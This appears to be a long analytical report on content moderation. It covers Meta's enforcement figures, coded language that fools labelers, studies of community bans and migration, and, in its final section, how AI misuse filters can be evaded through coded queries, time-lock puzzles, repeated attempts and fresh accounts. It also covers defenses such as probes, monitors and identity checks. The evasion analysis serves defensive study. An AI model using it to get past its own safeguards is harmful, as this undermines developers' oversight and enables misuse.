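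Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million in the same quarter of 2024, and on 5.1 million bullying posts, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The hateful-post figure fell partly because Meta had narrowed its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes.

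Meta estimated that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of that quarter. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

Bullying is a better test of what the removals had achieved. Meta acted on 35% fewer posts, yet the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, an increase Meta attributed to a spike in March. Many of the posts Meta stopped removing may have had few viewers or broken no rule. Removal counts are evidently a poor guide to how much harm a filter prevents.

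Violent and graphic content followed a different course. The table assembles its prevalence on Facebook from Meta's successive reports.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers were trained and worked |
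| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence in mid-2026 was about three times its level before the policy change. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of that increase the policy change caused. Meta attributed some of the increase in the first half of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise largely to a change in how reviewers labeled the samples, so figures from before and after the labeling change are not comparable.

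Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which runs to the second quarter of 2026, contains the best sign that newer filters help. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that AI tools would also start helping to measure prevalence, so some of the drop could come from the new way of measuring.

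Meta now also publishes its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Nearly one removal in 10 was therefore wrong. In 2025 Meta reported its mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything users posted. That percentage is much smaller because it divides the same mistakes by all posts instead of by removals. If users posted 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

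An outside count is far less favorable to Meta. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a US campaign group, reported a fourfold rise in threats and hate speech since the policy change, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The group attributed the rise to the looser speech rules and to users seeing more political content. It measured the volume of hateful content, whereas prevalence is a share of views, so hateful posts could multiply without much change in prevalence if few people saw each one. The group and Meta may also disagree about which posts count as hateful.

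### Judging the account

Because users can easily change their words, platforms also judge who is posting and how they behave. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Facebook used to find fake and hijacked accounts that its other checks had missed. The system computes more than 20,000 features per account. Many of them come from the account's friends and other connections, because a spammer can control how many friend requests an account sends but not how many its friends send.

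A spammer could try to blend in by befriending real people, but many would refuse, and a large number of rejected requests is a warning sign.

Training such a system requires more labeled accounts than people can provide. Xu and colleagues therefore first trained a neural network on a huge set of rough labels from simple automatic rules, then used a much smaller set of human labels to train the final classifiers. They estimate that the system caught about 27% of the abusive accounts that the other defenses had missed. During their evaluation they saw no sign that attackers had adapted to it.

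That is better evidence of durability than any of the figures for text filters, though it comes from Facebook's own staff. It also concerns a different kind of evader, because Xu and colleagues excluded real people who break the rules from their own accounts, a group that would include most creators who use algospeak.

Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily active people rose from 4% to 5%. Because both figures rose, the increase in removals may just mean that attackers created more accounts.

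### Disguises that fool the labelers

A prevalence sample includes posts that the filters missed, but reviewers still have to recognize the violations. A reviewer who doesn't know that "accountant" can mean "sex worker" will label a post that uses the code as harmless. Meta has two people review some samples and a third settle disagreements. This corrects careless errors, but the reviewers will still miss a code that none of them knows.

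Successful evasion can therefore look like progress. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views go to violating posts, and reviewers recognize all the plain violations but only 30% of the disguised ones. When 10% of the violating views go to disguised posts, the platform measures a prevalence of 9.3 per 10,000. If new coded language spreads and the disguised share reaches 60%, the measured figure drops to 5.8. The platform would report a fall of 38%, although people were seeing as much violating content as before.

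Changes in labeling have moved real figures by at least that much. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to better training and procedures for reviewers. If so, the earlier reviewers had missed about a third of what the later ones found, in a category where violations are often obvious. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for an earlier rise in violent content.

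Language models could help as labelers because they recognize more slang than most reviewers do. But a disguise that gets past the model enforcing the rules may also get past the model measuring prevalence, especially if they are the same model. In laboratory tests, disguises that worked on one model often worked on others. Dobi and colleagues check their labeler against a "gold set" of examples with trusted labels, but this check can reveal the labeler's errors on a disguise only if the set contains that disguise.

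Some harm also moves to places the sample doesn't cover. Meta's measurement includes the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. If a group responds to removals by moving from public posts to private messages or another company's service, measured prevalence falls just as it would if the group had stopped.

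## What happened after communities were banned

Bans are a better source of evidence than platforms' own figures on whether people have stopped or moved elsewhere. When a platform closes a whole community on a known date, researchers can compare what its members did before and after, sometimes on several sites. But people's behavior also changes when they lose interest or react to the news, so the results depend heavily on whom each study compares the members with.

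### Comments on either side of a threshold

The study closest to everyday filtering, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), did not involve bans. It examined 412 million public comments that American adults wrote on Facebook in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author.

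Comments just below and just above the deletion threshold are very similar, as are the people who wrote them, but Facebook is far more likely to delete those just above it. Comparing how these people behave afterward is therefore close to a randomized experiment. Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold, for instance after a user's report, and left up some above it. To correct for this, the researchers divided the jump in later behavior at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. As an invented example, if deletion is 40 percentage points more likely just above the threshold, and users there later have 0.04 fewer comments removed on average, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.1 fewer comments removed (0.04 ÷ 0.4).

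The table shows the results for authors with no recent violations and for threads that had 20 or fewer comments when the deletion happened.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Author's comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Author's posts and comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later comments hidden or deleted in the same thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
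| Later comments in the same thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

Deleting a comment roughly halved the number of rule-breaking comments that Facebook caught from its author in the following week. Much of the drop came from authors writing less, but the share of their comments caught breaking the rules also fell by a quarter, from about 1.8% to 1.3%. After four weeks, the authors were writing about as much as the comparison group, but Facebook was still catching fewer violations from them. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had similar reductions.

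Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its author did later, possibly because only deletion came with a warning. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might work better at a different threshold and that it still protects readers. They may have underestimated the effect of deletion, because Facebook hid many of the comments they compared with deleted ones.

The study's main weakness is that it counts only the violations that Facebook caught. An author who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have reformed. Evasion is a less convincing explanation for the other people in the thread, whose hidden or deleted comments also fell, by 0.88 on average. Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything, so they had no new reason to disguise their words. It is more likely that they broke fewer rules because the deletion removed a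 comment that would have provoked them.

The results apply to people whose comments scored near the threshold. Many of them had probably lost their temper in an argument, and they may be much easier to deter than someone who sells forbidden goods or recruits for a violent group.

### Reddit closes 2,000 forums

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own topic and volunteer moderators. On June 29, 2020, after weeks of protests over the killing of George Floyd, Reddit prohibited hateful content and immediately banned about 2,000 subreddits, but not their members. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) tracked those members through an archive of 2.1 billion comments, nearly every public comment on Reddit in 2020.

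Reddit named only the ten largest of the banned forums. For the rest, it gave the first letters of each name and the average number of daily users, which the researchers used to identify the 112 forums with more than 100 daily users. They counted 189,000 people as affected because they had commented in at least one of these forums between January and March. The researchers compared these people with everyone else on Reddit, and also with users of similar forums that Reddit had not banned. They excluded comments inside the banned forums, because the ban would reduce those to zero even if nobody changed their behavior.

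Affected users were no more likely than others to leave Reddit. Those who had spent the largest share of their time in banned forums began to comment more elsewhere on the site. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report this increase as 10% in their introduction but about 5% in their results. The increase came from left-wing users, who posted about 15% more comments, while right-wing users showed no change. Some of the extra comments were in forums that people already used, and the rest were in forums they first tried in the weeks after the bans.

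Affected users also wrote 0.38 fewer slurs per 1,000 comments. The researchers call this a reduction of about 20%, but they divide it by 1.86, the average for all users. Affected users averaged 3.81 over the year, so the reduction was about 10% of their own rate. When the researchers compared comments within the same discussion thread, the reduction was still 0.30, so affected users had not simply moved to politer conversations.

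The most involved users used fewer slurs per comment but wrote more comments, and these changes partly cancel out. If they wrote 5% more comments with 10% fewer slurs in each, the total number of slurs they used outside the banned forums fell by about 5%. If they wrote 10% more comments, the total hardly changed.

The ban probably reduced slurs mainly by closing forums where people wrote far more of them than they did on the rest of Reddit, rather than by changing anyone's language. Going by the paper's tables, the 112 forums had about 313,000 comments a week, with perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 slurs. The change in language elsewhere comes to only about 700 fewer slurs a week, though all these figures are rough.

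Members of the banned communities briefly replied to one another more often in other forums, probably because they were discussing the ban. The increase did not last, which suggests that they did not regroup there. Unaffected users did not reply to them more often than before, so there was no sign that they had invaded other forums.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko suspect that members had carried habits from the banned forums into other discussions, and gradually lost them. This would explain why the largest declines were in the kinds of slurs that each political group had seen most often in its banned forums. However, people who had barely used these forums changed about as much as those who had spent much of their time in them, which is odd if exposure to the forums was the cause.

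The data do not cover other websites. The researchers note that Parler, a social network popular on the American right, had no surge of new members linked to the ban. However, at least one forum, r/gendercritical, set up its own site.

### Removing the leaders

Facebook has tried removing an organization's core members all at once while leaving its audience in place. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023), both researchers at Meta, studied six such operations against hate organizations. Each operation removed several hundred people. The researchers sampled 26,359 people who had viewed or engaged with the removed members' content, and compared audiences whose leaders Facebook had just removed with audiences whose leaders it had not yet removed. The order of the removals depended on when investigators finished collecting evidence, so it probably had little to do with how the audiences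 were behaving.

Audience members had viewed an average of 4.9 hateful items per day, and this fell by almost half an item after the removals. They also viewed less hateful content from other sources, so the missing posts of the removed leaders accounted for only part of the decline. The organization's closest followers viewed and posted more hateful content at first, but within two months they were doing less of both than they would have without the removals.

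A Facebook classifier identified the hateful items, though a dictionary of slurs, phrases and organization names gave similar results for the viewing of hateful content. The data cover only Facebook, so some of the most loyal followers may have calmed down there because they had found the organization elsewhere.

Other accounts on the same platform can also take the place of removed ones. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examines what happened after Twitter removed accounts under a "five strikes" policy. Other right-wing communities supplied a larger share of the content, which could be partly because the removed accounts no longer supplied any. But tweets from right-wing commentators also spread 88% more widely, which is harder to explain by the absence of the removed accounts.

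### Communities that moved together

r/The_Donald was a large forum for Donald Trump's supporters. r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who believed that their looks condemned them to rejection and loneliness. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting. Both forums' leaders had already discussed leaving Reddit, and they steered members to new websites of their own.

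*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before each community's move with the 120 days after. The researchers fitted a trend to each period and measured the jump between the two. This design has no outside comparison group, so anything else that happened around the same time could affect the result. The researchers checked one such event, the killing of George Floyd, and their main results for r/The_Donald held when they excluded the weeks after it.

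Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community, and fewer newcomers joined either one. The average member of the new Trump site wrote 73 posts, up from 37 on Reddit. This rise doesn't show that the ban made people more zealous, because most of the less active members had not moved. The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both sites and assumed that each belonged to one person. These people had already averaged 127 posts on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted about 40% less.

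Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Perspective to measure toxicity only in posts that mentioned one of the community's preoccupations, such as "leftists" or "feminism". In the Trump community, the share of these posts that Perspective rated as highly toxic rose by 42%. It rose by about 32% among people with matching usernames, so the change can't be explained entirely by milder members leaving. Members also wrote "we" and "us" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. In the incel community, toxicity did not clearly change.

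Many banned communities went to Voat, a barely moderated imitation of Reddit that ran from 2014 to 2020. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) studied two of these communities. FatPeopleHate, which Reddit banned in 2015, mocked people for their weight. GreatAwakening, which Reddit banned in 2018, promoted QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal that supposedly plotted against Trump. The researchers used the surge of new accounts on Voat and matching usernames to estimate how many members had moved there.

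| | FatPeopleHate | GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the time of the ban | 70,739 | 24,569 |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Toxic comments on Reddit before the ban | 29% | 21% |
| Toxic comments on Voat after the ban | 36% | 30% |

The figures for toxic comments cover only people who used the same name on both sites. Most of them wrote less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but QAnon believers who had left Reddit completely wrote about the same amount. GreatAwakening members also tended to talk to the same people as before. Monti and colleagues suggest that many FatPeopleHate members treated the forum as a casual pastime, whereas QAnon was part of its believers' identity. Criminologists found a similar difference between casual offenders and committed ones.

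Some members who stayed on Reddit also kept discussing the same subject. Of the GreatAwakening members with matching usernames who stayed, 70% posted in r/The_Donald in the next six months. Members of FatPeopleHate tried to open more than 99 replacement forums, but Reddit quickly banned those too. Only 6% of the matched FatPeopleHate members who stayed started using a similar forum.

Committed users were also more likely to stay when a campaign against a hate forum caused intermittent outages for several weeks. HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities*, a repost of a study, reports that activity and traffic fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half the core members stayed. The publicity also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic during their first few weeks.

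### The people already on Voat

Voat also had forums about games, technology and funny pictures, whose members may have had no interest in Reddit's banned communities. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these forums with their Reddit equivalents. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity on Voat rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to more than 0.24 in mid-2018, then leveled off. In r/funny, the Reddit equivalent of the largest of the six, average toxicity stayed at about 0.13.

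Newcomers made up most of the active users, and for the first few years they mainly replied to one another. In most months, fewer than 5% of them became as well connected as the leading established members. If they changed the tone of these forums, they did it through their numbers, without becoming influential individually. Tomašević and colleagues therefore recommend that a site expecting many newcomers limit how much new accounts can post, instead of looking for a few ringleaders.

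They call their findings descriptive, and there are good reasons not to attribute the whole increase in toxicity to the bans. No one knows which newcomers came from Reddit. Toxicity rose gradually, and its turning points differed between forums and did not coincide with any one ban. The number of established users who were still active fell from about 800 to about 200, so average toxicity could have risen because less toxic users left. Voat's technology forum, which faced the same influx, was hardly more toxic over the whole period than Reddit's.

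The effect also reached relatively few people. After the first wave, the six Voat forums together had 2,000 to 3,000 regularly active users, while r/funny alone had about 250,000 active users a month. The doubling of toxicity was bad for the people who had settled on Voat, but the same posts could have done much more harm on Reddit.

Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted activity in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after several bans.

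| Community | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after |
|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening | 3,727 | 36,051 |
| CringeAnarchy | 369 | 2,048 |

Ahmed found no uniform pattern in the increases, although they look like mass migration. In the CringeAnarchy community, activity began to rise before the ban and later fell back. In the FatPeopleHate community, the number of messages about moving from one site to the other rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share of all messages fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because the total grew faster. Neither figure measures how many people moved, and Ahmed did not try to match individual users.

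### Tracking visits instead of words

Many members of these communities read without posting, and someone who leaves Reddit may go to any of a dozen other sites. To track both silent readers and people who move, researchers can pay people to install software that records which sites they visit. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used two panels of such people, run by the research company Nielsen.

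On January 11, 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which stayed offline until late February. Researchers compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December with similar people who had instead used other fringe networks, such as Gab or Telegram. Both groups lived through the same political events, but only the Parler users lost their main site.

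| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe networks, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Displacement seems to have been nearly complete here. The final comparison includes only 996 people, so it could have missed a modest net change in either direction. Visits are also a crude measure because they don't show what someone read, though changes in wording can't affect them.

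Parler's users had already chosen a fringe network, and close substitutes were easy to reach. Ordinary Twitter users responded less strongly when Twitter banned Trump that same month. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, analyzed the browsing records of 12,400 Twitter users. Visits to alternative networks and news sites jumped after the ban, then tapered off. Use of Twitter didn't change immediately and declined slightly over time. The people who began using alternative sites kept using Twitter too, so counting departures from Twitter would have missed them.

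Use of alternative social networks rose mainly among people who read a lot of right-leaning news. Readers of left-leaning news used Twitter more. The ban came two days after the Capitol attack, and everyone in the sample used Twitter, so the effect of the ban is hard to separate from the effect of the news.

A ban can also make people more loyal to their new site. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examines Gettr, another alternative to Twitter. People banned from Twitter posted much the same content on Gettr as people who still used both networks, but were more likely to stay. The paper also cites earlier research in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab, another fringe network.

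### When evasion affects the measurements

Most of these studies measure harm with a list of slurs or a classifier, so a decline in measured hate can mean either that people became less hateful or that they switched to coded language.

Affected Reddit users' rate of slurs fell by about 10%, which is small enough that a change in vocabulary could account for it. The researchers would have seen the same fall if these users had kept writing just as many hateful comments but replaced one slur in ten with a word missing from the researchers' dictionary. The dictionary includes leetspeak and other common respellings, but not newly invented terms.

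Di Lizia and Shevchenko doubt that members disguised their language after the ban. Reddit had banned forums, not individuals, so members had little to gain by doing so. The ban was also sudden, and people who had just lost their meeting place would have found it hard to agree on new words. These are good arguments, but the fall took about ten weeks to level off, which is long enough for a new term to spread. They plan to compare users' whole vocabularies, which might reveal new terms that a fixed dictionary would miss.

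The same problem can make harm seem to increase when people move to a site with fewer rules. Members of r/The_Donald may have hinted on Reddit at things they later wrote plainly on their own site. Perspective would then score their posts as more toxic even if their views and their readers' understanding had not changed. Reddit's moderators also deleted posts, and any removed before the archive copied them would make the old forum look milder than it was. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the rise in toxicity to the loss of Reddit's moderation. Some of the rise may therefore be existing hostility that a classifier could now detect.

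On Voat, the bias could run in either direction. Tomašević and colleagues used a classifier designed to detect implied hatred as well as open insults, but it could still miss the site's own slang. Because that slang changed over seven years, the classifier may have missed more in some years than in others.

Automated measurement can be inaccurate even when nobody is trying to evade it. Ahmed wrote search patterns to find messages about moving between Reddit and Voat, then had a person label a sample of 609. The patterns found only 13% of the relevant messages, and 80% of their matches were wrong. People often referred to the move in ways that were clear only from context. A search for broader discussion of the two sites and their rules found 97% of it. A tool can therefore be good at finding a general subject but nearly useless for finding a specific meaning, as a study of coded hate would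 need to do.

Some of the evidence is much less vulnerable to this problem. Parler's former users visited other networks, whatever they wrote there. Affected Reddit users no longer replied to one another at an unusual rate. Participants in Facebook threads didn't know that a comment had disappeared, so they had no reason to disguise what they wrote. These results support both conclusions, since the Parler result is evidence of displacement and the other two suggest that removal can reduce harm where it happens.

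### How much harm remained

Multiplying each group's remaining activity by its change in toxicity roughly estimates how much toxic material it still produced after moving. This is the displacement calculation from the crime studies, with toxicity as a proxy for harm.

| Group | Activity after the move | Change in toxic share | Toxic output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Incels | 27% of earlier posts | No clear change | About 27% |
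| r/The_Donald | 45% of earlier posts | Up 42% | About 64% |
| GreatAwakening members who left Reddit for Voat | About the same | Up about 43% | About 143% |
| Parler users | No clear change in fringe visits | Not measured | Unknown |

The estimate for r/The_Donald assumes that toxicity rose as much in all posts as in those the researchers scored. The estimate for GreatAwakening uses the average increase for everyone who used the same name on both sites, and it covers only the most committed third of the community. The total for the whole community could have risen or fallen.

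Some harm usually moved elsewhere, but the total fell in the two communities with the clearest before-and-after counts. Only a committed minority seems to have produced more than before. On a site that a group built for itself, hateful posts mostly reach people who agree with them, whereas on Reddit they can appear in front of people who were looking for something else. Both new sites also attracted fewer newcomers, which suggests that the bans limited recruitment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that because a ban slows a community's growth, a platform that acts early leaves fewer people to move.

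They also caution that nobody knows how toxicity and activity translate into real-world damage. If a group posts half as much but becomes more radical, that may or may not be an improvement, depending on whether the danger comes from the size of its audience or from a few people who act on what they read.

Displacement could be more likely after filtering words than after banning a community, because a filter doesn't break up the place where members might agree on a new code, and respelling a word takes far less effort than moving to another website. Displacement after filtering should therefore appear more often as new wording, which is the kind that slur counts and classifiers measure worst. But filtering could also make displacement less likely, because losing one comment gives people much less reason to leave in anger than losing a whole community.

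The Facebook threshold study is the better guide to occasional offenders, and it suggests that deletion deters them. None of the ban studies measured what sellers or organized groups do when a platform filters their words but lets them stay.

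## How an AI system's filter differs from a platform's

Applying the platforms' record to AI means arguing by analogy. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Platform filters and AI filters are both classifiers that judge what a message means from its form.
2. On platforms, users who adapted kept finding forms that the filters missed and readers understood.
3. People who want forbidden help from an AI system can adapt in the same way, at no greater cost.
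4. Therefore AI filters will lose recall against people who adapt, and much of the harm they block will reappear elsewhere.

An AI system's filter and a platform's are both classifiers, but an AI filter can use more than the text of one message. The evidence from platforms supports only a milder version of the second step. Evaders kept finding new forms, but heavy disguise lost them readers, and constantly maintained filters still stopped many casual offenders. The weakest step is the claim that AI users can adapt just as easily, because the two settings differ in ways that affect how hard it is to adapt.

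### Who makes the argument and who resists it

Most people who compare AI with social media focus on how companies should behave and say little about how long filters last. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023) gave the example of Midjourney, an image generator that used the kind of crude word list that platforms had used, and refused any request containing words such as "cervix". In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) wrote that the work of testing AI systems by acting as adversaries "echoes the early days" of content moderation, when companies let their own engineers decide what counted as harmful and often overlooked harms to women and minorities.

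Some people with experience of platforms draw a hopeful lesson from it. Carozza and Nossel (2025), members of the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, say in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that moderation once seemed a weak check on dangers but has gradually proved able to slow them. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who worked on safety at TikTok, also wants AI companies to build on what platforms learned, but points out that AI systems can act as well as carry other people's words. The World Economic Forum (2024) cautioned that not every lesson from platforms will apply to AI.

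The case against relying on filters comes mainly from computer scientists, who reason from how language models work. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that sees only the model's answer. If the user and the model might share a private code, any harmless-looking answer could encode a forbidden one, so the only way to be certain of stopping forbidden answers is to block everything. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and control who has access and what users do, instead of waiting for a better classifier.

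The proof assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes. The paper also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is permitted. Virus scanners face the same obstacle, and people still find them useful, so the impossibility of a perfect filter reveals little about how well an imperfect one works.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) raises a different problem. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The essay therefore recommends placing most defenses where the harm happens, using tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

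This kind of misuse needs no disguise, just as a mild post can lead viewers to a fringe site without breaking any rule. An AI filter misses what the model misses because it sees the same conversation. But Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child abuse images. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others around it, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

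Developers who defend filters accept much of the critics' case. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on filters at the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom are at the UK's AI Security Institute, treat filters as one layer among several. Their hypothetical developer also trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities, closes accounts, pays people who report weaknesses and retrains the filters every day. So developers and critics disagree less about whether a filter can fail than about how much protection is left when it does.

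### Who has to understand the disguise

Fillies and colleagues describe a moderation system as a bystander to a conversation between people. With an AI system, the intended reader is a machine too. The evader needs only that one reader, which may be able to follow a code nobody else has seen. This removes the main limit on algospeak, which is that heavily disguised posts lose their audience.

Disguising a question can still make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, very hard multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when they asked plainly, but 49% under one method of disguise and 32.3% under another. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the second method removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers are not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two methods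 suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

An evader needs a message that the model can interpret but the filter can't. A developer could close that gap with a filter as capable as the model, but running one on every message would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much faster than the model can't always work. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one.

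The proof shows that such models can exist, though the researchers admit the one they construct may be contrived. They add that a weakness in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, had also seemed artificial before thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

The result covers only filters without access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer system includes a probe, a simple classifier applied to that activity as the model generates text. The probe can use information the model has already computed, and it adds almost no computation of its own. A platform can't do the same because it has no access to its readers' thoughts. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of such methods, but a filter can be useful without a guarantee. In a trial on real traffic, the Anthropic system flagged only one exchange in 2,000.

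An AI filter can check both the request and the answer, whereas a platform has only the post. Cunningham and colleagues found that a coded answer can look innocent on its own but be easier to recognize alongside the request that set up the code. The all-or-nothing result about private codes doesn't apply to a filter that reads both. However, a filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect when permitted answers from several conversations add up to something forbidden. This limitation helps only people who already know how the parts fit together.

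In other cases the harm itself is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues imagine a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They prove that a filter can fail on such answers even if it has more computing power than the model.

### What the evader learns and risks

Someone using an AI system usually sees within seconds whether a request has worked, while a creator on a platform is left guessing from a drop in views. The AI user also doesn't lose followers when an attempt fails. These differences make adaptive evasion much faster.

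A developer can withhold some of this information by separating detection from blocking. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes that automated monitors pass the most suspicious exchanges to human experts to review later. A user who got an answer wouldn't learn that a monitor had noticed until the developer closed the account. The proposal also suggests sending doubtful questions to a weaker model that couldn't help much. A novice might not realize the answer was poor, though Redwood Research concedes that any visible change of this kind gives evaders something to practice against.

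Closing an account hurts a creator with 500,000 followers far more than it hurts someone who opened an AI account that morning. The AI developer can make a ban a stronger penalty by asking for proof of identity. Redwood Research suggests requiring a passport for a separate service that answers advanced biology questions.

Accounts also give the developer more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is far easier to judge an account from hundreds of queries than each query as it arrives, and that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter misuse. But careful review takes staff, and *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) noted that AI companies had much smaller safety teams than the big platforms. Account-level enforcement also doesn't help with open-weight models, which people can run without an account with the developer.

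New techniques also spread differently. A code on a platform has to become widely known to be useful, so the platform can learn it too. A technique for getting past an AI filter works just as well for someone who keeps it secret, and it may last longer that way, but it then helps only one person. Once somebody publishes it, thousands of people can use it the same day. The US standards agency NIST warns that when a weakness is found in one company's system, attacks on other systems that share it usually follow soon. Developers can watch the forums where techniques are published, and the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues even buys techniques on black markets to train its filters on them.

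### One attempt in a thousand

On a platform, the harm from a missed post depends largely on how many people see it, so a filter that stops 99.9% of violating views prevents most of the harm. But if an AI system helps one person build a weapon, that single failure could cause more harm than its filter prevented.

Suppose a filter lets through one harmful attempt in 1,000. If 1,000 people each try once, it stops 999 of them on average. But if one person makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so that person has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

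Attempts are independent only if knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of the next. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the answer depends on whether attempts are independent.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance | 63% |
| 1,000 attempts, but only one person in ten has the skill to succeed, with a 1% chance each time | 10% |
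| 1,000 attempts, starting at 0.1%, with the chance doubling every 250 attempts as the person learns | 98% |
| The developer closes the account after ten failures, and the person can't open another | 1% |

When skill varies between people, the average attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success, but most people never succeed however often they try. Repeating a failed message a thousand times doesn't help either if the filter gives the same result each time. After one success, though, the next is much easier, because the same technique will probably work again until the developer finds it.

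Bans force the evader to keep finding new accounts. If an account is closed after ten failed attempts, someone who wants the original 63% chance needs 100 accounts. At five minutes each, that adds about eight hours of work. If each account required a different person's passport, very few people could get that many.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the whole defense by how many hours an attacker needs to get past it. Hired attackers keep their accounts during the test, but each time they do something that would have gotten them banned, the testers add the time needed to get a replacement account to the total. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer can then compare the total with how long a real attacker would probably keep trying.

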